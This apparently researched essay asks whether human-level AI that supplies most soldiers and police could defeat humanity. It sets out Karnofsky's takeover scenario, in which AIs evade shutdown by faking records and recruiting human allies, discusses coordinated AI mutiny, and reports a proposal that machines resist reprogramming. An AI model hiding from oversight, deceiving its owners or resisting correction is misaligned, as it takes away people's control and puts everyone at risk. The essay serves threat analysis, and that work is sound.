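# Could a human-level AI population match humans militarily if it supplied most soldiers and police?

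## What is being asked, and what the terms mean

States rely on human soldiers, police officers and guards to fight wars and keep order, and a government that loses their cooperation tends to lose power soon afterwards. AI systems may come to do this work. If they drove the armoured vehicles, flew the aircraft, patrolled the streets and guarded the prisons, they would make up most of the country's capacity for violence, even though humans might still outnumber them many times over. The question is whether an AI population in that position could match or beat the humans militarily while being no more intelligent than they are.

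The last condition matters because the best-known arguments about dangerous AI assume superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, which might invent new kinds of weapons or talk its way past every guard. A claim about soldiers and police doesn't depend on that assumption. With ordinary human intelligence, armies defeat other armies, and garrisons have held down populations much larger than themselves. AIs that could do a soldier's job about as well as a soldier would be able to do what human soldiers can. How much that is depends on numbers, equipment, supply and command, which people can at least partly measure. If the claim holds for human-level AI, it presumably also holds for anything stronger.

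### Karnofsky's argument and the narrower claim

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the general case in a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He leaves aside whether AIs would ever want to attack anyone and asks what would happen if they attacked together. He uses "defeat" literally, to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody. He first recaps the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older argument about an AI with "cognitive superpowers", such as hacking and manipulation far beyond human skill. He then argues that AIs could defeat humanity even without such superpowers.

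Karnofsky's reasoning starts from an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Developing such a system costs far more than running it, so its maker could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies. The copies would earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thinks the AI population could reach the billions this way, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. He asks the reader to imagine an equally large population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the Internet, which would worry most of us.

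These AIs have no bodies, however, and they run on servers that people can switch off. Karnofsky replies that a large enough population would find somewhere safe from shutdown. It might use promises or threats to recruit human allies who would rent servers for it, or fake its records so that a company's machines appeared to be doing the company's work. It would then get money, research weapons and build robot factories. The details are speculative, as he says, because the plan has many steps and people could notice and interrupt it at most of them.

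*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where readers questioned two of those steps. One doubted that AIs with different owners could trust each other enough to plot. If they can find one another by email, the reader asked, what stops a human overseer from posing as an AI and asking about the plans? Another argued that AIs that wrecked civilisation would lose the power stations they depend on unless robots could take over the work, and that robots with a person's physical abilities were a long way off.

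The narrower claim assumes that humans have already built the machines and handed over the weapons, for reasons of their own such as cost or rivalry with a neighbour, so the AIs would not have to acquire an arsenal in secret. It develops a point in the appendix to Karnofsky's essay, which observes that widely used AIs might already be operating many drones and other military equipment, in which case defending a piece of territory "could be pretty straightforward". Karnofsky's AIs catch up with humanity in population and resources, and he says that these totals are what matters. In the narrower claim the AIs remain a minority, so any advantage has to come from the military and police posts they hold.

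It also assumes, as Karnofsky's version need not, that people would hand over most soldiering and policing to AI. The researcher Carl Shulman gave a reason to expect this in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In a world with thousands or millions of robots for every human, he argued, keeping AI out of the armed forces would come close to disarming, and a ban would hold only if someone could stop whoever broke it. He added that no army yet had automated tanks and planes with robots to maintain them. His argument has less force here because the question requires far less automation than he imagined. Where people still outnumber the machines, a country could more plausibly keep human soldiers without falling hopelessly behind.

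### Human-level AI, AI populations and automated forces

*Human-level AI* means an AI that can do roughly what a capable person can do and is not assumed to be cleverer. The term describes the AI's skill, not its body or stamina. An AI with the judgement of an average sergeant might pilot a drone that no sergeant could outrun, and it would not need sleep. Its *fighting quality*, the damage one fighter does per unit of time compared with an opponent, could then be well above a human's. The same AI would be a poor soldier in a robot that could not climb stairs without falling.

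The *AI population* is the number of AI copies running at once, with each copy counted as one worker or soldier. This makes comparison with human populations easy but a little misleading. One copy might steer several drones. A hundred million copies in data centres that control no weapons add no firepower, though they might do a great deal of planning, design and hacking. The count is therefore a poor measure of military strength unless we also know what the copies control.

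An *automated force* is an army or police force in which machines do most of the work that soldiers or officers once did. That work has to include supply and repair, because human mechanics could halt an army of tanks that fight by themselves by refusing to service them. The definition excludes much of what people loosely call robot warfare, in which a person drives or fires a *remotely operated* machine from a distance and can still refuse an order. Only *autonomous* machines, which choose their own movements or targets within a task, replace that person.

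In late 2026, the leading AI systems do much of the work that a skilled person does at a computer, and they have surpassed experts in parts of programming and mathematics. Robots that have to walk, climb, carry and repair things are well behind. Some of the most consequential military uses of AI have been in software rather than robotics. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) describes an Israeli system that flagged 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, with a known error rate of 10 per cent, while human review of AI-generated targets shrank to roughly 20 seconds per strike. "Human-level" in the sense used here would mean being able to do both desk work like this and physical work such as searching a house or holding a trench.

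### What would count as matching humans militarily

A force is *militarily competitive* if it can defeat, deter or hold down an opponent, or inflict more harm than an attacker is willing to accept. These achievements differ greatly in difficulty, and much disagreement about AI and war probably comes from people having different ones in mind.

Winning a battle requires causing more destruction than the enemy can in one place for hours or weeks, while holding territory requires staying for years, with electricity, fuel, spare parts and replacements for whatever breaks. The LessWrong readers argued about how much AIs would need if no humans worked for them. One thought that running power plants, driving lorries, gathering materials and building more robots would take at least many thousands of humanoid robots, and that a million would probably be enough. Another answered that the AIs could get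 by for decades on existing chips, scrap metal and salvaged machines, and put off mining and making chips. Both were guessing, but much of the disagreement over whether AIs could keep going after a victory comes from the difference between these guesses.

Controlling civilians is harder in another way, because the force has to tell fighters from bystanders and get people to work, pay taxes and stay indoors when told. A machine that can flatten a district may not help with any of this. The United States won most of its battles in Afghanistan, but the Taliban still retook the country in 2021.

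Deterrence requires much less, since the defender only has to convince an attacker that attacking would do the attacker more harm than good. Karnofsky uses both the highest and the lowest standard in the same essay. By "defeat" he means total defeat, but his AIs first reach a stage where their base has enough destructive power, and enough human friends, that people hesitate to attack it, as they do with many fairly small countries today. An automated force might well reach that stage without coming close to total victory, so evidence that machines can deter an attack should not count as evidence that they could govern a population.

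### How few people supply organised force today

The idea of a minority prevailing over everyone else sounds less strange given how few people serve in existing armies and police forces. Karp's *Estimating Global Military-owned Firearms Numbers* (2018) puts the armed forces of 177 countries at about 22.1 million active personnel, 60.9 million reservists and 12 million paramilitaries. His *Estimating Global Law Enforcement Firearms Numbers* (2018), also written for the Small Arms Survey research project, gives 19.3 million sworn police officers in a world of 7.519 billion people. The shares below are calculated from these counts.

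| Group | Millions of people | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Active soldiers | 22.1 | 0.29% |
| Police officers | 19.3 | 0.26% |
| Active soldiers and police | 41.4 | 0.55% |
| Soldiers, police and military paramilitaries | 53.4 | 0.71% |
| All of these and reservists | 114.3 | 1.5% |

So about one person in 180 was a serving soldier or police officer. The numbers are rough. Karp leaves out many smaller agencies, such as customs and prison services, and official rolls can be greatly inflated. Iraq, for example, listed 275,584 police when one study found only 37,000 available. Our World in Data warns that the standard international series on military personnel, which counts active troops and paramilitaries but not reservists, relies on estimates for some countries.

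The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that the average rate of armed forces personnel fell from 638 per 100,000 people in 2008 to 518 in 2026. This appears to be an average across countries, in which a small, heavily armed state counts as much as India. That would help explain why it is so far above the 294 per 100,000 implied by Karp's world total. The institute links the fall to technological warfare, which may be right, but several European countries ended conscription in the same period and would have shrunk their armies anyway.

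War raises the share less than one might expect. Ukraine has had about 2 per cent of its people in active service during Russia's full-scale invasion, and North Korea, one of the most militarised states, has just under 5 per cent.

An AI population could therefore take over all of this work while being far smaller than humanity. Some forty million machines, each as useful as one soldier or police officer, would replace everyone now serving. That number might not be enough to subdue the other 99 per cent of people. Today's small forces suffice partly because most people comply most of the time, and because soldiers and police belong to the society they guard and can draw on it for recruits, food and information. A population that regarded the AI force as an enemy might mobilise many more people than serve in peacetime, as several countries did in the world wars.

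Civilians would not start unarmed. By Karp's count, they own about 857 million firearms, nearly 85 per cent of the world total, while militaries hold 133 million and police 22.7 million. Soldiers and police are an organised minority whose advantage comes from artillery, aircraft, armour and people who go where they are sent, rather than from the number of rifles they hold. An automated force would take over these advantages too.

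### Whom the machines obey

"AI against humans" can describe two different conflicts. In one, AI forces obey a few people, such as a president, a general or the head of a company, and fight everybody else on their behalf. Such obedience is called *singular loyalty* when it goes to one leader or small group above the law. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, called it "extremely unstable" for all the equipment to follow a single general, and Shulman said that protecting democracy would come to depend on "the loyalties of those machines".

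In the other conflict, the AI forces *mutiny*, meaning that they disobey their human commanders together. They obey no one else either, so the former commanders are on the same side as all other humans.

The military problem depends on whether a human leader commands the machines or the AIs mutiny. Under a human leader, the machines act together on command. Mutinous AIs have to coordinate themselves across different makers, owners and countries, and the LessWrong objection about trust applies fully to them. If they fail, rival governments go on commanding their own machines, and humans don't face a united AI population. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many fears about new weapons, but thinks it gives no protection once the AIs on all sides cooperate. The two cases also differ in supply. A dictator with an automated army can still have human farmers, electricians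 and mechanics, willing or coerced, while AIs in revolt would have to coerce such people or do without them.

The remedies can also conflict. On 80,000 Hours, Shulman and Wiblin both wanted automated forces to reject illegal orders, as the law requires of human soldiers. Shulman also wanted them to resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, since otherwise a usurper could rewrite the machines that refused. Such a force would be harder to use for a coup, but it would also be deciding for itself which orders and reprogramming were legal. If it decided badly, its rightful commanders might be unable to correct it.

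## How better fighters can beat more numerous ones

An outnumbered AI force would need better fighters to match its human opponents. How much better each machine would have to be depends on how the two sides fight. The usual method of estimating this dates from the First World War, when the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov independently wrote equations for how two armies wear each other down.

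### Lanchester's two laws

Suppose that A machines fight B armed people, and that everyone on each side can see an enemy and shoot. Each machine puts *a* people out of action per day, and each person destroys *b* machines per day, so *a* and *b* measure fighting quality. The machines' losses depend on how many people are shooting at them, and the people's losses on how many machines are:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

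*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) eliminates time by dividing one equation by the other, which gives aA dA = bB dB. Integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, the machines can't reach zero first, so they win. A side's strength is therefore its quality times the *square* of its numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger force does more shooting and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

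If 100,000 machines fought 1,000,000 armed people, the people would have ten times the numbers and so a hundred times the strength. For the machines to win, each would have to be more than 100 times as good a fighter as a person. At exactly 100 times, the two sides would wipe each other out. At 200 times, about 71,000 machines would survive.

The outnumbered side needs a much smaller advantage in quality when nobody can aim. Gunners who shell a wood without seeing who is in it hit more people if the wood holds more people, so each side's losses depend on both armies' numbers: dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB. Dividing one equation by the other cancels AB and shows that aA − bB stays constant. Each side's strength is therefore its quality times its numbers, and machines outnumbered 10 to 1 need to be only 10 times as good to match their opponents. Lanchester got the same linear law for ancient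 hand-to-hand combat, where men waiting behind the line add nothing until someone in front of them falls.

Under aimed fire, 100,000 machines would each have to be 100 times as good as a soldier to fight a million people to a draw. If each machine were only ten times as good, counting it as ten soldiers would wrongly predict a draw. MacKay warns against this shortcut because it treats quality as if it were numbers.

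B is also the number of people actually shooting, which may be a tiny part of a population. Civilians' firearms matter only if their owners turn up to fight. If 900,000 of the million never arrive, the machines face equal numbers and need only a slight edge. If all of them arrive, but in ten successive groups of 100,000, the machines need to be 10 times as good even under the square law because, as MacKay shows, splitting an army into N parts that fight one after another divides its strength by N. With a hundred groups of 10,000, any edge would be enough. An automated force that controlled the roads and the telephone network might gain more by keeping people apart than by shooting better.

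Some of the machines would also have to support the others instead of fighting. In a simple case MacKay works through, support units raise the fighters' effectiveness in proportion to the number of supporters per fighter, and the best split puts half the force in support, so only 50,000 of the 100,000 machines might fight. A leader with human mechanics and drivers could send nearly all the machines to fight, but AIs in revolt would find that much harder.

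MacKay also doubts that the square law describes the opening of a fight between a few excellent units and a crowd, because the few can find targets everywhere while the crowd can't take advantage of its numbers. He gives modified equations in which the small force loses units in proportion to its own size, not the crowd's. If the machines are 50 times as good as people, these equations leave about 82,000 of the million people when half the machines have been lost. The remaining 50,000 machines would then win even under the square law, although the original machine force would have lost if the square law had applied from the start.

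### Replacing losses during the fight

Both laws assume that each side fights with what it has on the first day. Suppose instead that factories deliver *p* new machines per day:

dA/dt = p − bB and dB/dt = −aA

The same method shows that the machines now win if aA² is greater than b(B − p/b)², where A and B are the starting numbers. The factories replace as many machines as p/b people destroy. If a thousand people destroy one machine a day, the million people destroy 1,000 a day at first. Deliveries of 500 a day then make up for the losses caused by half a million people, and the quality that the machines need to win falls from 100 times a person's to 25 times. At 900 a day, machines slightly better than people would win. At 1,000 a day, the machine force never shrinks, and even machines worse than people would win in the end.

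However, the fighting could last for years. Deliveries of 900 machines a day come to about 330,000 a year, more than three times the original force, and production needs metal, chips and electricity while the enemy tries to blow up the factories. Breakdowns also have to be subtracted from deliveries. The human side can recruit too. If each machine puts one person out of action every ten days, a thousand recruits a day replace the losses caused by 10,000 machines. Fast production therefore helps most when it is much faster than mobilisation and the enemy can't reach the factories.

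### How well the laws fit real battles

The best evidence for the square law comes from the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima, a Pacific island that American forces took from Japan. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a fit in which the square law accounts for 99% of the variation in the data. But the linear law accounts for 90%, and the logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own size, accounts for 94%. Because these three incompatible laws all fit so well, the battle is a poor test of which is right.

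The three laws fit larger battles much worse. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) tested them against daily records of Kursk, the 1943 tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union, and the Ardennes, Germany's last western offensive. None of the laws fitted well or consistently beat the others. In *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, Fricker (1998) had already rejected both the linear and the square law for the Ardennes, after adding air sorties and extending the data to the whole campaign.

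*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reviews an earlier analysis of Kursk that counted only the troops who fought each day. In that analysis, the linear law had an R² of 0.62, the logarithmic law 0.54 and the square law 0.29. Splitting the battle into phases, such as attacks on prepared defences and withdrawal, raised all three to about 0.8. However, a model that ignored troop numbers and used only the average losses in each phase also reached 0.8, so knowing what the armies were doing each day predicted losses about as well as also knowing how many soldiers they had.

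In their own analysis, Pincombe and colleagues found that a side's losses at Kursk tracked its own numbers better than the enemy's. Commanders send more troops where they expect a harder fight, which alone could produce this pattern, but the researchers doubt that explanation. They looked at ammunition instead. For most of the battle, the amount of German small-arms fire was unrelated to the number of German soldiers present. But the amount of fire multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers correlated strongly with Soviet losses (0.89). If this holds more widely, counting fighters is misleading whichever law one uses, and a machine that carries more ammunition and keeps firing could match many soldiers who mostly take cover.

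Other researchers have estimated from data the power to which numbers should be raised. Osipov used many historical battles and proposed 1.5 for large ones. A later analysis by D. S. Hartley, which MacKay cites, implies about 0.7. A force outnumbered ten to one would face very different requirements under these two powers.

| Rule | Power of numbers | Quality needed when outnumbered ten to one |
|---|---|---|
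| Square law | 2 | 100 times |
| Osipov's rule for large battles | 1.5 | about 32 times |
| Linear law | 1 | 10 times |
| Hartley's estimate | 0.7 | about 5 times |
| Logarithmic law | 0 | any advantage |

So the figure of 100 is probably too pessimistic about the machines in a large land war, but the records don't support any particular replacement. MacKay thinks the results vary too much for such fitted models to be of much use in predicting a battle.

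### Biddle on how armies use what they have

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues in *Military Power* that battles usually depend more on force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its troops and equipment, than on the number of soldiers or the quality of their weapons. Since about 1914, he says, firepower has been so deadly that troops who cross open ground in a mass die. Competent armies respond by spreading out and hiding, moving in small groups that act on their own initiative, firing to keep the enemy under cover while they move, and holding reserves well back. Biddle calls this the modern system.

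Better weapons help little against an army with good tactics, but a great deal against one without them. Iraq had modern equipment in 1991 and used it badly, while the North Vietnamese did well with much poorer equipment. The value of numbers also depends on tactics, since a large army that exposes itself may be destroyed before it can use its size. Biddle found that the standard measures of military capability predict winners no better than a coin toss.

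He applied the argument to drones and guided weapons in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). He estimates that artillery caused about two casualties per hundred shells in the First World War, three in the Second and eight in Ukraine. He reads this as a steady trend, which he attributes to armies adapting by dispersing, hiding and jamming. That reading is open to doubt because the rise from three to eight is large, and the figure for Ukraine rests on Ukraine's own count of Russian casualties before the summer of 2023. Andriy Zagorodnyuk takes the opposite view in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), presenting Ukraine as driving a change in doctrine.

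A historical comparison in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, supports Biddle's view. It draws on historians who argue that cavalry dominated medieval battlefields because the Roman institutions that produced disciplined infantry had collapsed, not because horsemen were inherently better. Drones might likewise look unbeatable until an army trains to face them.

The outcome of a contest between machines and people therefore depends heavily on who the people are. Good weapons do best against exposed opponents, such as a million untrained civilians with rifles. If the million were soldiers trained to hide in woods, they would be far harder to kill, and the machines might need many times the quality to beat them. Many human armies fail to learn the modern system because it is complicated and requires rulers to trust junior officers. Human-level AI could learn it by definition, and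 a ruler who was sure of the AI's obedience would have less reason to fear its initiative. Today's drones mostly fly well but have little ability to work out when to hide or whom to support.

Spreading out also hurts the side with more people, because their advantage is greatest under the square law, which requires them to fight together. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones have made gathering deadly, because sensors detect a large formation and more drones then arrive. Troops must mass to take or hold a place, but doing so gets them killed on the way there. He thinks Lanchester's laws apply only once one side has suppressed the other's drones and the forces meet at close range.

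For longer-range combat, Davis uses a model by the naval researcher Wayne Hughes, in which missiles or drones arrive in salvos and the defender shoots some down. Losses in each exchange depend on how many get through. If a base can stop 90 drones at once, a salvo of 80 does no damage, but a salvo of 100 lands ten hits. A weaker but dispersed force that fires first can destroy a stronger one before it fires back. The model gives a large advantage to an attacker that can time a hundred launches to the second, and to a defender that has no target large enough to be worth a hundred drones.

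### Where the quality might come from, and what could undo it

AI could make an army fight better without being cleverer than people, most obviously because it can be copied. An army has to train each human recruit from the beginning, and training a good pilot takes years. Once somebody has trained an AI to fly or shoot, every further copy has the same skill at almost no cost. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that if an AI's goals don't refer to itself ("hold this bridge" rather than "let me survive"), its copies all have the same motives, and their makers can predict their behaviour from a great deal of data.

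An enemy could exploit the same uniformity. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone with an exact copy of an AI can experiment on it until an attack works, then use that attack on the whole "copy clan". For example, a pattern of paint that makes one machine misread a lorry as a bush will probably fool every machine with the same software until its makers find the fault and update them all, whereas a trick that distracts one human sentry may fail on the next. An army could limit the damage by training several different AIs, but it would lose some of the savings and predictability.

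Hacking is worse than destruction because, as Bostrom and Shulman note, it can give the attacker control of the machines. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force under aimed fire is its average quality times the square of its total numbers. By that measure, 100,000 machines that are 100 times as good as people can just fight a million people to a draw. If the enemy destroys 30,000 of the machines beforehand, the rest have about half the strength they need, but if it captures those 30,000 and uses them itself, the rest have only about an eighth.

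Machines also need not fear death. Lanchester's equations assume that both sides fight to the last, which people rarely do. If the million scatter after losing three in ten while the machines keep going, the machines need to be 51 times as good rather than 100 under the square law, and 3 times as good rather than 10 under the linear law. Bostrom and Shulman expect that some groups of AIs with a common goal would have a military advantage because they would not care about individual casualties, provided that the group could recover and better achieve its aims. A commander with 500 expensive robots and no factory to replace them would still have to be careful with each one. Fear also keeps soldiers behind cover, so somebody would have to train similar caution into machines that lacked it.

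Machines don't get tired, but their batteries limit how much computing they can do. Davis estimates that carrying a powerful data-centre chip and a spare battery would add about 1.5 kilograms to a drone, and that the battery would run the chip for roughly ten seconds. Most drones therefore leave heavy computing to a ground station. This is a serious problem for human-level AI in particular, because a small steering program fits on a drone, but the broad judgement of a good sergeant currently needs far more computing than a small drone can power. Unless that changes, the AI will have to run elsewhere and send its decisions to the drone over a communications link.

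The enemy can jam radio links and the satellite signals that many weapons use to navigate. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable is immune to radio jamming, but it must stay tethered. The alternative is to make the machine skilled enough to finish its task alone, but then no one else can check whether a person it detects is a soldier. Larger vehicles can carry bigger batteries and better computers, though they are also easier to hit.

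Deception works against both machines and people, and the mixed-force formula suggests that it is very effective. If the million people put out a million dummies that the machines can't tell from real fighters, the machines waste half their fire, and each machine has to be 200 times as good as a person instead of 100. Machines can use dummies too. Human-level AI should recognize a crude dummy about as often as a person would, but a dummy that fools one copy of an AI may also fool the other copies.

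### Tests against human pilots and commanders

Drone racing is one of the clearest ways to compare AI and human skill, because both kinds of pilot fly similar drones around the same course. The human pilot sees through a camera on the drone and steers by radio.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a program trained in simulation with a champion drone pilot in a laboratory contest. The program's best lap took 5.10 seconds and the human's 5.19. The researchers delayed the program's start by 50 to 250 milliseconds to match human reactions. They used the near-tie as a baseline for races with several drones, so that any differences in those races would come from tactics. But 42 cameras around the room measured the drone's position up to 400 times a second, and such cameras would not be available in enemy territory.

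Without such help the results are less consistent. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), written for the institute that built the losing drone, reports that the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone by five heats to four in Abu Dhabi in January 2026. The AI often led early and flew faster laps, but it crashed more. In the deciding heat it clipped a gate and couldn't recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the AI's team, said that humans can recover from a mistake in the air and that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from a nearby drone could make the AI lose control. When four autonomous drones flew the course together that day, two hit gates almost at once, another spun off and only one finished.

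A different AI had won the same contest in April 2025. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, built at Delft University of Technology. The drone had one camera and motion sensors, with no outside positioning. The course ran twice through eleven gates, each 1.5 metres wide, in a hall 100 metres long. The drone beat three human world champions in successive knockout rounds, finishing the first two in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds. The official results list no times for the final. The fastest human time in the knockout was 19.14 seconds. The network that steered the drone has only three layers of 64 artificial neurons and sends commands to the motors 500 times a second.

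But the other three AI teams all lost to humans in the first round, and the Delft drone was less reliable when it flew faster. Its fastest network completed only one of four real flights, though it had finished 94 of 100 runs in simulation. Bahnam and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the drone's vision that their simulator didn't reproduce. The most reliable network completed 38 of 43 real flights but averaged 23.69 seconds, slower than several of the humans. A military drone that crashes three times in four may still be useful if it is cheap enough, but a machine meant to patrol a town every day would have to be much more dependable.

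These programs have improved a lot since Swift, the first to beat champions, whose results appeared in 2023. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions on an indoor track of seven gates. It flew with its own sensors, but its makers had trained it using motion capture. Cars are harder to race, and autonomous ones, which once barely got round a circuit, were still a few seconds off human pace by September 2026 (Maher 2026, *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit*). All these results measure steering at speed on a known course. They give no evidence about searching a flat, clearing a jammed gun or carrying a wounded person down a staircase, which require hands and balance, where robots remain much weaker.

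Tests with fighter aircraft show a similar gap between simulation and real flight. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI fly a Gripen fighter, with a safety pilot on board, in long-range practice engagements, including one against a real aircraft. They didn't announce how many engagements the AI won. In 2023 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had an AI fly a modified F-16 at close range against an F-16 with a human pilot, and it didn't publish a score either.

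A more famous result is older. In August 2020 DARPA staged simulated gun fights, and a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The simulator gave the program perfect information about where its opponent was. The program also took head-on shots that air forces forbid in training because the aircraft might collide. Those shots may count in the AI's favour, since a machine that can risk a collision can use tactics that a pilot can't. But the perfect information is a strong reason not to read the score as a forecast, given what happened to the Delft drone when it had to rely on its own sensors.

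Language models have mostly played war games as heads of government, not as soldiers. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on 21 simulated crises in which leading models ran nuclear powers. In nearly all of them, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and more than a hundred national-security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices resembled the experts' overall but differed considerably on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. Games like these measure how readily a player escalates, which in a commander might frighten opponents or start a war it can't win. They don't measure whether an AI could move supplies, read a battlefield and outmanoeuvre a competent human general, the skills it would need to command an army well.

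## How many AI soldiers and police there could be

An automated force needs AI software to make decisions and machines to act on them. Running another copy of the software takes only more chip time, but each drone, vehicle or walking robot has to be built from motors, batteries and metal. By a generous count, the world's chips could run several AIs for every serving soldier and police officer, far more than there are machines for them to control. Factories make small flying drones by the million, but in 2025 they made only tens of thousands of robots that walk or drive into danger.

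### Karnofsky's sum with old and new figures

Karnofsky's several hundred million copies, in Cold Takes, come from a single division. He took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing a human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. He assumes that training the first such AI takes 10³⁰ operations, an operation being one addition or multiplication, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Once training ends, the same chips can run copies instead:

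10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

That is about 317 million years of work, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million, so the developer could run 300 million copies for a year. He compares this number with the US armed forces and the world's working-age population. It is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, even counting reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the roughly five billion people of working age. It is also more than seven times the 41.4 million soldiers and police officers in Karp's counts.

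Karnofsky assumed both inputs, choosing values that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036. His figure for training compute is about ten times what Cotra expected to be available by then, and his figure for the compute needed to run the AI is a tenth of her central estimate.

Current models take far less computation to train. Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Dividing 10²⁶ by the same 10¹⁴ gives 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 AI-years. That is a year of work by roughly as many AIs as the New York police has uniformed officers. Many models would yield fewer AI-years, since backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic as adding that they often used "considerably less". Another user replied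 there that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. A model trained with 10²⁷ operations would yield about 320,000 AI-years.

One of Karnofsky's readers on LessWrong had already questioned the wide gap between training and running costs that produces the 300 million. The reader argued that a language model's tokens, or word fragments, cost about as much to process in training as in use, within a factor of ten. If a company spends as much on running a model as it did on training it, the model therefore processes about as many tokens in use as it did in training. Suppose that a model was trained on ten trillion tokens and that a person's job takes ten tokens a second. The company could then run the model for 10¹² seconds, which is again 32,000 AI-years. Reaching 300 million would take about ten thousand times as much training data, and the reader thought that developers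 could find at most a thousand times more. So the population would level off, and further spending would improve each copy instead.

The reader gave a 30 per cent chance of an exception if developers trained repeatedly on the same text or had AI generate more. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so a shortage of human text is probably less of a limit than it looked.

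The objection matters less if we don't use the size of a training run to estimate how many AI soldiers and police there could be, since a developer can rent more chips. The size of the training run is a better guide for a government that refuses to run its military AI on anyone else's computers, although even that government could buy more chips.

### Counting all the chips

The LessWrong post *Counting AGIs* describes the more general method of dividing all the available computing power by the amount needed to run one human-level AI. To illustrate scale, it gives an example in which a hundred million such AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce.

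Since chips differ in speed, *AI Chip Sales*, by the research institute Epoch AI, counts them in equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations a second counts as 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were operating. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second at the low precision common in AI. The operating chips could therefore do about 3.2 × 10²² operations a second, enough for about 320 million AIs at 10¹⁴ each.

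This is almost the same as Karnofsky's figure, by coincidence, but it assumes a training run ten thousand times smaller than his. The chips could also keep those AIs running year after year, whereas his budget would last one year.

The result depends mostly on the running cost, which nobody knows for an AI that could really do a soldier's job.

| Operations a second to run one human-level AI | AIs for one year on a 10²⁶ training budget | AIs on all chips operating at the end of 2025 |
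|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 320,000 | 3.2 billion |
| 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 32,000 | 320 million |
| 10¹⁵ (Cotra's central estimate) | 3,200 | 32 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 320 | 3.2 million |

At Cotra's central estimate, all the world's AI chips would have run fewer minds than there are soldiers and police officers today, but growing chip sales would soon have changed that. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch also estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold again in 2026, the stock would reach about 53 million by the end of the year, enough to run a billion AIs at Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each one needs. Some of those chips would not yet be installed in data centres.

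These sums use the speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. Epoch warns that real performance can differ, and most of its sales estimates could be off by about half in either direction. Performance also depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which these sums leave out because they count only operations.

Kimi K2.6, a current model, has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, but it uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Each parameter used takes about two operations, so a token takes about 64 billion. Writing 35 tokens a second would need only about 2 × 10¹² operations a second, and the chips of late 2025 could in theory have run 14 billion such sessions. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, worked out with Luke Emberson how many tokens Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could actually serve.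 Their figure, which appears in a round-up headed *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, was about 20 billion a second, enough for some 570 million sessions at 35 tokens a second each. An AI agent, which works through a long task by itself, would need more than one session's share of that capacity because it keeps rereading a growing record of what it has done.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated the number of agents from forecasts for 2025 to 2027 of the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips the industry can make. They calculated how many chips could be made with that memory, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek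 V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

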